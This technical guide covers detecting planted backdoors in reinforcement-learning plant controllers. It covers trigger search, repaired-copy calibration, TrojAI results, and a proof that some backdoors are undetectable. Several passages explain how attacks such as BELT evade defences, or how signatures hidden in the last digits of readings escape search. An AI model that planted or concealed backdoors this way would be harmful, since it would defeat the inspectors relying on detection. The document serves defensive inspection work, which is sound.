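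The first check repeats the rollouts from starting states that the search never used. If the harm disappears, the candidate fails, because the search fitted peculiarities of its sample. If the harm occurs in only some rollouts, the candidate needs a closer look. For example, an offset of +18 °C overflows the tank in only about 11% of rollouts if the true temperature varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 3 °C, so the inspector should also try holding the reading at 68 °C.

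It also helps to compare the candidate trigger with random changes of the same size to the same sensor readings. If the random changes do as much harm, the inspector has learned only that the policy depends on that sensor. In the TrojAI experiments, optimised patches always did better than random noise or plain black ones.

A candidate passes the restart check if several independent searches end at the same readings and similar values. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) reports similar agreement among triggers recovered from backdoored encoders, which are networks that turn images into lists of features. These triggers clustered towards the corner with the planted square, while those from clean encoders were scattered across the image.

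For a controller, agreement between restarts is weaker evidence that a trigger was planted, because searches also converge on natural weaknesses. In the tank example, most restarts would converge on the level gauge. The inspector should group the restarts by result and check every group, since keeping only the most common result would discard the backdoor.

### Finding the channels and the edges

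To reduce a candidate trigger to the fewest channels, the inspector restores one altered reading to its true value and repeats the rollouts. If the harm remains, the inspector can drop that reading from the candidate. They then retest the remaining readings, because some may matter only in combination.

The next step is to map the edges of the region. A coarse sweep shows roughly where the harm starts and stops, and repeatedly halving the interval around each edge then locates it more precisely. 50 °C is harmless and 68 °C is harmful, so halving that interval eight times locates the edge to within 0.1 °C.

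A candidate trigger typically passes if it is confined to a region in a few readings and the controller behaves normally on every side of that region. It is hard to explain why a clean tank controller would respond at 68 °C but not at 60 or 75 °C. A candidate fails if the harm depends on slight changes to dozens of readings, or if the harm grows as a reading moves further from its true value, as it does with the false level reading.

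Some planted triggers would fail this check, including InfrectroRL's, which lie at the end of a sensor's range, and the traffic triggers, which involve every reading the policy observes.

### Running the same search on clean policies

The inspector can test the candidate on clean policies for the same task, as Ashcraft and colleagues did with their trigger blocks. They should also run the whole search on each clean policy, with the same limits, penalties and number of restarts. The candidate passes if it has no effect on the clean policies and searching them turns up only much larger changes. If a clean policy fails under a similar change, the candidate is probably a natural weakness.

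The number of clean policies limits how strong this evidence can be. If the suspect were also clean, the chance that it would need the smallest change would be 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean policies. Getting that chance down to 5% takes 19 clean policies.

The calculation assumes that the clean policies and the suspect were trained in the same way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that a difference in training can cause false alarms, using a detector that examines the weights of language models. The detection threshold came from clean models trained with a single recipe, and two clean models trained at a quarter of that recipe's learning rate scored 5% and 6% above it. Rescaling each model's weight changes removed both false alarms. An inspector who doesn't know the supplier's recipe should vary the algorithm, network size and learning rate among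 the clean policies.

### Plausibility and unlearning

A candidate trigger passes the plausibility check if the plant or an attacker could produce it. A real state must be one the simulated plant can reach, and a false reading must be one that someone could create by tampering with the sensor or its data. If the candidate is impossible, the inspector should repeat the search within physical limits, because a usable trigger may lie nearby. Passing is little evidence that the trigger was planted, since a reading from a faulty level gauge could also pass.

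For the final check, the inspector trains a copy of the policy in a trusted simulator, using the true reward and sometimes including the candidate trigger, until the copy behaves normally. The inspector then searches the copy for triggers again. The candidate passes if the copy keeps its normal return and the new search finds only changes that also harm clean policies. Liu and colleagues report that injected backdoors are easier to remove than natural ones, which often reflect real similarities between classes.

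If the new search finds a similar change to the same readings, the retraining may have removed only part of the region. A candidate that changes other readings may be a second backdoor. Even if the new search finds nothing, the copy may not be safe to use, because retraining against a recovered trigger can leave the planted one working, as it often did in Chen and colleagues' tests.

### A repaired copy as the reference

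Training 19 clean policies takes a lot of compute, and an inspector who can train one good policy might prefer to install it instead of the suspect one. *Pick your Poison* proposes calibrated trigger inversion, which compares the suspect network with a repaired copy.

The method is for image classifiers. It first fine-tunes a copy on a small set of trusted images, pushing the copy's internal features away from the original's while keeping its weights close and its accuracy high. For each label c, it then searches for a trigger T that minimises

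CE(f(T(x)), c) + CE(f_r(T(x)), y)

where f is the original network, f_r is the repaired copy, y is the image's correct label and CE is cross-entropy. A good solution fools the original but not the copy. Natural weaknesses tend to fool both, because the two networks are so similar, and therefore score badly. The objective has no penalty on size, so a planted trigger doesn't have to be small to be found.

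The method scores each trigger on separate test images. *Pick your Poison* describes this score as the difference in the trigger's success rate before and after repair, but the printed algorithm subtracts the repaired copy's accuracy. A perfect planted trigger would then score close to zero, because the repaired copy would classify almost every image correctly. Subtracting the trigger's success rate on the repaired copy makes more sense.

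For patch triggers, calibrated inversion separated backdoored from clean networks better than Neural Cleanse at every level of poisoning tested. Across six attacks, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. On the larger ImageNet dataset, it was at least 0.95 for four attacks, but 0.63 for one that warps the image and 0.55 for one that uses an adversarial pattern as its trigger. The repaired copy is probably still vulnerable to that pattern, as a clean network would be. The ImageNet results come from only a few networks per attack.

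An attacker who controls training, as the supplier of a controller does, can do more. *Pick your Poison* tested a backdoor confined to a small random subset of the weights, with an adversarial pattern as its trigger. The backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, and the AUROC was no higher than 0.66.

For a continuous controller, an equivalent search would maximise

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(T(sᵢ)) − π_r(T(sᵢ))‖ − λ·size(T)

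where π_r is the repaired policy. A false level reading moves both tank controllers equally, so it no longer attracts the search. A temperature reading of 67 °C moves only the original. The inspector still needs restarts, because the two policies behave identically below 66 °C.

Repairing the copy is the difficult part. The three neurons that produce the tank's backdoor are inactive at normal temperatures, so ordinary training at those temperatures gives them no gradient and leaves them unchanged. The original and the copy would then share the backdoor, and the search would miss it. Training the copy with random temperature readings would solve this, but requires the inspector to know that the task doesn't depend on temperature. The inspector could also delete neurons that are never active in normal operation, which would work on the tank. But in the *Pick your Poison* tests, a repair based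 on that idea left two of the six CIFAR-10 backdoors working every time.

### Does the candidate imitate a normal input?

Other methods look at how a candidate affects the network's internal features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) explains the idea with a linear classifier. Each class has a weight vector built from its training examples, and the target class's vector also includes a contribution from the poisoned examples. A clean class with unusually distinctive examples can therefore mislead a detector that looks for the class with the highest achievable score.

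Yang and colleagues restrict the search to inputs orthogonal to all of a class's clean examples. For a linear model, every clean class scores zero on these inputs, while the target class keeps the part of its score that comes only from the poisoned examples. For deep networks, they add a penalty when the triggered input's internal features resemble the class's normal features. The penalty can be added to Neural Cleanse and other existing searches.

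Liu and colleagues make a similar comparison after the search. They find the smallest set of neurons for which swapping values between two classes also swaps the labels. If the recovered trigger works through mostly the same neurons, they treat it as natural. This removed 78–100% of the false alarms from ABS, but raised the rate of missed backdoors by up to 30%.

Both methods need class labels. For a controller, the inspector could instead compare states that call for the same action. A false low-level reading affects the tank policy's neurons exactly as a nearly empty tank would, so the policy is responding normally to incorrect information. A temperature of 67 °C, however, opens the valve through neurons that an empty tank would leave inactive. This comparison would wrongly classify a backdoor as natural if it reused the policy's normal features, as a backdoor that makes the policy treat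 one object as another could.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Inspectors can easily confuse three claims about a candidate trigger: that the policy has a dangerous input region, that somebody planted it, and that the recovered region matches the attacker's.

To show that the region is dangerous, the inspector needs harmful rollouts from fresh starting states in a trusted simulator and a realistic way for the controller to encounter inputs in the region. This evidence can be enough to reject the controller, whether or not the trigger was planted. For example, if a temperature reading of 68 °C makes a tank overflow, the damage is the same whether the cause was sabotage or a programming mistake.

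Liu and colleagues are more tolerant of natural backdoors in classifiers. They argue that these are inevitable and that users can work around them, while a model with an injected backdoor shouldn't be used at all. Some weaknesses of controllers are inevitable too. A false level reading can mislead any controller that uses a gauge, so adding a separate switch that closes the inlet at a high level is better than rejecting the controller. But a tank controller doesn't need to respond to temperature, so there is little reason to accept one that overflows because of it.

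A natural weakness that is rarely triggered by chance is still a risk if an attacker can trigger it deliberately. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that associates sports fields with schools. The owner of a military base could disguise the base as a school by building a sports field, without tampering with the classifier.

The clean-policy comparison, the region's clear edges and easy unlearning all make it more likely that somebody planted the region, but the network's weights alone can't show that it was deliberate. A training simulator that accidentally gave the wrong reward between 66 and 70 °C could have produced the same controller. To rule that out, investigators would need the reward code, the training data or the simulator. Knowing the region's origin would help the inspector decide whether to trust the supplier's other products, but the inspector can reject this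 controller without it.

To show that the recovered region matches the attacker's, the inspector must know the planted trigger, which is normally possible only with test policies or when investigators obtain the training code. Matching behaviour isn't enough, since in one TrojAI model a patch on a traffic sign reproduced the effect of a trigger that was actually an image filter. *Pick your Poison* also warns that a method can detect an anomaly without faithfully reconstructing the trigger. When it used triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse to repair CIFAR-10 networks, the success rate of one blended trigger fell only from 94% to between 72% and 84%.

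This last claim matters if the inspector wants to keep the controller and block the trigger. A filter that rejects temperature readings from 67.6 to 68.4 °C would protect the tank in the example, but only because, as the formula shows, no other temperature reading causes an overflow.

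## What an empty search shows

If a search returns no candidate that survives the checks, the policy may be clean, or the search may have missed the backdoor. Some kinds of miss leave signs in the search's records, but the inspector can learn how often the other kinds occur only by testing the search on policies with known backdoors.

### Why searches miss triggers

| Cause | Sign in the records | Next step |
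|---|---|---|
| Wrong trigger form | Harm in a few rollouts that share some condition | Search that condition directly |
| Wrong objective | Usually none | Rescore discarded candidates by return |
| Size limit too tight | Best candidates sit at the limit, or the search returns no change | Loosen the limit |
| Too few restarts | Recent restarts still find new weaknesses | Run more |
| Rollouts miss the relevant operating condition | Gaps in the states visited | Start rollouts in the missing states |
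| Rollouts too short | Plant still drifting when the rollout ends | Run them for longer |

A search with the wrong trigger form can still find signs of the backdoor. In the tank example, adding 18 °C to the temperature reading caused an overflow in about 11% of rollouts when the true temperature varied. The average harm is small, so the search might discard this candidate. But in every harmful rollout, the true temperature was within 0.4 °C of 50, which suggests that the policy responds to a fixed range of readings. A trigger made of a sequence of readings may leave no such sign, because no single reading has any effect.

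The size limit can also hide a trigger completely. The tank's backdoor begins 5.33 standard deviations above the average temperature. If the inspector limits changes to 5 standard deviations, no temperature candidate will activate the backdoor, and the search will come up empty as it would for a clean policy. Similarly, a search restricted to directions with little variance cannot return a trigger that resembles normal data.

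A wrong objective is hard to notice because the search still appears to work. A consistency search on a controller with reversed responses returns no change, as it would on a clean one. BIRD's search does the same if the attack left the critic's predictions unchanged.

To judge whether there were enough restarts, the inspector can group their results and count the groups that only one restart found. Dividing that count by the number of restarts gives the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next restart will find a new group. If 100 restarts produced six such groups, the chance is about 6%, so it makes sense to continue. A count of zero is encouraging, but the search could still have missed a small trigger region.

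Rollouts can miss a trigger even when the simulator contains it. In Randomized LavaWorld, one of the grid puzzles built by Ashcraft and colleagues, the trigger is a cross of five lava squares. The policy sees only a 7-by-7 area in front of it, so it can reach the goal without seeing the cross. Before scoring an episode, Ashcraft and colleagues therefore recorded whether the trigger had come into view. A plant controller might have a backdoor that works only during start-up or at high inflow, so the inspector should record which conditions occurred while each candidate was active.

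Rollouts can also be too short to show the damage, which may build up slowly, as it did in *PolicyCleanse*. If a tank level is still rising when a rollout ends, that is a reason to extend the rollout.

### Triggers that must match almost exactly

Many searches succeed by finding something close to the planted trigger. In *BELT*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) use the term "fuzzy trigger" for an altered trigger that still activates the backdoor. They argue that most leading defences for image classifiers depend on finding one, and they designed an attack that removes fuzzy triggers.

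BELT adds two groups of images to the training data. The first group has the exact trigger and the attacker's target label, as in an ordinary backdoor attack. The second has altered versions of the trigger but keeps the correct labels. The network therefore learns to respond to the trigger and ignore patterns that resemble it. Qiu and colleagues report that this helped four older attacks evade seven defences, with almost no loss of attack success or normal accuracy.

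They measure how precisely a backdoor responds by its exclusivity:

1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^(r√N)

Here δ_max is the largest change that leaves the trigger working, and δ_b is the change that moves each of the trigger's N pixels to the far end of its range, which has width r. A score near 1 means almost no altered version of the trigger works.

For example, if the tank's temperature range of 0 to 100 °C is rescaled to 0 to 1, the trigger is at 0.68 and the far end of the range is 0, so δ_b has size 0.68. The backdoor has some effect up to 2 °C away, so δ_max is 0.02 and the exclusivity is 0.97. Reducing the tolerance to 0.2 °C raises the exclusivity only to 0.997, but random restarts need about ten times as many attempts. If the trigger requires two sensors and both tolerances shrink by the same factor, about 100 times as many attempts are needed, and with three sensors about 1,000 times. The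 narrower tolerance also removes the partial responses that might have guided a gradient search towards the trigger.

Ashcraft and colleagues used similar training for a different purpose. In their Colorful Memory puzzle, the policy sees an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. The trigger, a pattern of coloured wall squares, makes the policy choose the other object. With six colours, there are about 10 million possible patterns for the nine squares at the end of the corridor, 216 for the three in the starting room, and about 2.2 billion for all twelve.

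To stop the policies responding to patterns similar to the trigger, Ashcraft and colleagues ran ten copies of the puzzle in parallel during training. Two contained the trigger, four had ordinary random walls, and four had walls that differed from the trigger in a few squares. They rewarded normal behaviour in the eight copies without the trigger. They were trying to make the policies more reliable, but an attacker who trained policies this way would also leave fewer approximate triggers for an inspector to find.

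Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a very exact trigger is harder for the attacker to use. Suppose a temperature sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the trigger region is 0.4 °C wide, only about 31% of readings will fall inside it, even when the true temperature is exactly at the centre. For physical triggers, the inspector can therefore use the sensor noise to choose the narrowest region worth searching for. An attacker who alters the data after it leaves the sensor does not have this difficulty.

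### The TrojAI reinforcement-learning rounds

TrojAI provides the largest body of evidence on detecting them in reinforcement-learning policies. It held competition rounds on LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld in 2023, and on Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium in 2024. The teams submitted detectors that took a policy and returned the probability that it contained a backdoor. For the last three rounds, the programme's analysts studied the more successful detectors:

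| Round | Policies | Teams | Detectors | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 296 | 5 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 5 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 4 | 8 | 0.950 |

The averages flatter the field, because the analysts included only detectors that had already met a performance threshold.

Safety Gymnasium is the closest of these tests to a plant controller, since its observations and actions are continuous. Two of the four teams each had one qualifying detector, which scored above 0.98. The third team had one that scored 0.960, and the fourth had five that averaged 0.932. Together, the eight detectors classified about 90% of policies correctly.

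The analysts also split the policies by how often they succeeded at the triggered task. Half succeeded at least 88% of the time, and these must be the backdoored ones, because clean policies in this environment almost never drive to the red circle. The detectors correctly classified 87% of the backdoored policies and 92% of the clean ones, so even these selected detectors missed about one backdoor in eight.

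Detection accuracy was 84% for policies that succeeded in at least 98.5% of episodes without the trigger, and 94% for the rest. It was also 84% for deeper networks, compared with 95% for shallower ones. An attacker who trains a policy carefully may therefore be harder to catch than the average accuracy suggests. These differences are less certain than they look because the 640 results come from eight detectors judging the same 80 policies, so they aren't independent.

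Agreement between detectors is also limited evidence that a policy is clean. In Colorful Memory, 12 of the 17 detectors misclassified the same policy.

High scores in these rounds are little evidence of how well trigger inversion works. In LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld, a classifier that used only statistics of the policies' weights scored 0.99 and 0.95. TrojAI's results list good scores for inversion methods in 17 rounds, including both LavaWorld rounds but not Colorful Memory or Safety Gymnasium. For reinforcement learning, the team behind the two LavaWorld scores describes the gradient method mentioned earlier, which doesn't reconstruct triggers. The Safety Gymnasium results list scores by team but no recovered triggers.

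No published test appears to have recovered a planted state-region trigger from an industrial controller. The nearest tests used opponents' moves, patches on a game screen or false measurements in a simulated wireless network as triggers. An inspector who searches a tank or boiler controller and finds nothing therefore has no published detection rate for interpreting that result.

The programme's general experience with inversion is also some reason for caution. Inversion worked best for small, consistent triggers, and could perform poorly when several triggers led to the same target or when the trigger looked like normal data. A trigger made up of a range of ordinary sensor values could easily look like normal data.

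### Looking at sensitivities instead of triggers

The gradient method in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) looks for differences in how clean and backdoored policies evaluate observations, using states without a trigger. For each state, it calculates the Jacobian, a table showing how much each output would change if each reading changed slightly. The outputs include the critic's value estimate and the policy's preferences among actions. A second network, trained on labelled clean and backdoored policies, then classifies the policy from these tables.

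In one LavaWorld example, some parts of the observation counted against moving into the lava for a clean policy, but none did for a backdoored policy. The detector scored an AUROC of 0.99 in LavaWorld and 0.98 when applied to Randomized LavaWorld without further tuning. Acharya and colleagues also report reliable detection on modified network architectures.

This method avoids several causes of an empty search, because the inspector doesn't have to choose a trigger form or a size limit. But it needs labelled policies for training, and preferably the critic. It also produces only a score, so the inspector has no trigger to test in simulation.

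No classifier could use Jacobians measured at normal temperatures to detect the backdoor in the constructed tank controller, because the controller behaves identically there with and without the backdoor, so the Jacobians are the same. A backdoor learned in training may leave traces during normal operation, as those in LavaWorld apparently did, but an attacker could try to remove them.

The two approaches work better together. The inspector can calculate Jacobians at unusual states that the trigger search visited, especially those where the policy came close to failing. If the Jacobians look suspicious but the search finds no trigger, the inspector has good reason to try other trigger forms before accepting the policy.

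### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that certain classifiers can contain backdoors that no practical search will find.

Their first result applies to any classifier, but only when the inspector can do no more than submit inputs and see outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks whether the input contains a valid signature, which the attacker could hide in the last digits of the input's numbers. If it finds one, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the two models differ, so restarting the search more times would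 not help.

An inspector with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. The second result holds even against such an inspector, but for a much narrower group of models. One type, based on random Fourier features, passes the input through fixed random cosine functions and trains only the final layer. The other is a network with one hidden layer of random weights. In both, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used to build the model. No efficient test can then tell whether the model contains a backdoor, even given the full model and its training data. The proof for the first type assumes that the continuous learning with errors problem is hard to solve, and the proof for the second assumes the same of sparse principal component analysis.

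Neither result shows that backdoors in ordinary control policies are undetectable. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts every layer of the network, and the second result doesn't cover that kind of training. A backdoor planted by changing rewards may leave traces in the weights, as the TrojAI results suggest.

Unlike a hidden signature, a state-region trigger has to be one that an attacker can reach with a real plant, so it needs some width. Random restarts can find it when only a few known sensors are involved. A signature in the last digits of a reading wouldn't survive sensor noise, so the attacker would have to insert it after the sensor. Rounding each reading to the sensor's real precision before it reaches the policy would destroy the signature.

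The theorem shows that an empty search, however long, cannot prove that the policy has no backdoor if the supplier controlled the training and could later alter the data.

### Testing the search on planted backdoors

The inspector can measure how often a search misses by running it on test policies with planted backdoors. For the tank, they might train 20 policies that each misbehave when one sensor reads within a band covering 4% of its range. The sensor, the position of the band and the harmful action should vary at random. The inspector fixes the search settings in advance and includes clean policies to measure false alarms. Ideally, someone else plants the backdoors so that the inspector doesn't know where they are.

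Before the search, the person who planted each backdoor should check that it works. Otherwise, a failed backdoor would count as a miss. Ashcraft and colleagues found that backdoors were much harder to plant in some environments than in others. In Safety Gymnasium, 239 of 240 policies learned to reach the triggered goal at least 95% of the time, but in Randomized LavaWorld only 99 of 741 did.

If the true detection rate is p, the chance of finding all 20 backdoors is p²⁰, which equals 5% when p is 0.861. So if the search finds all 20, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the search's detection rate is at least 86%. This is a one-sided bound; a two-sided 95% interval would start at 83%. The table gives the one-sided bound for other results.

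| Backdoors found | Lower bound on detection rate |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 18 of 20 | 72% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

The bound applies only to the family of triggers that the test policies represent. Finding 20 single-sensor bands doesn't show that the search can find a band a tenth as wide, a trigger that depends on two sensors, or one that depends on a sequence of readings. The inspector needs a separate set of test policies for each family. Their training method should also match the supplier's as closely as possible, because a backdoor added by editing weights may behave differently from one learned through rewards.

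If the search misses a backdoor and the inspector improves the settings, they need fresh test policies to measure the new detection rate. TrojAI had the same problem because teams could submit a new detector about every 12 hours and gradually fit it to the hidden test set, so the programme kept another set of policies to check for overfitting.

An inspector can test the search on the Safety Gymnasium policies that NIST published, checking whether it flags the right policies and recovers the right arrangement of blocks. Good results would apply only to that kind of trigger.

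Suppose the inspector initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the policy has a single-sensor backdoor, and the search would find 86% of such backdoors. If false alarms are negligible, an empty search lowers that chance to about 1.5%. If the 10% instead covers any backdoor, and half of it is for kinds of trigger that the search cannot find, the chance falls only to about 6%. Most of what remains comes from the untested kinds, so searching for another trigger family is then more useful than running the same search for longer.

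### What the inspection report should state

Readers can't judge the result of a search from the words "no backdoor found" alone. The table lists what a report should include, with invented entries for the tank controller.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy and simulator | Exact version of the policy file; simulator built by the inspector; no critic supplied |
| Attacker's assumed access | Can alter one sensor's data or heat the water |
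| Trigger forms searched | One reading offset or held at a fixed value |
| Trigger forms not searched | Combinations of sensors; sequences of readings |
| Objective and limits | Change in valve opening, then highest level reached; full sensor ranges, with no size penalty at first |
| Restarts | 200 per sensor; no weakness found by only one restart |
| Rollouts | 300 seconds each, from 20 starting states; start-up not simulated |
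| Rejected candidates | Level reading more than 0.8 m too low, which also makes 19 clean policies overflow the tank |
| Calibration | Found 20 of 20 planted single-sensor bands covering 4% of the range; flagged 1 of 20 clean policies |
| Conclusion | No single-sensor trigger found; detection rate at least 86% for bands like those planted; other trigger forms untested |
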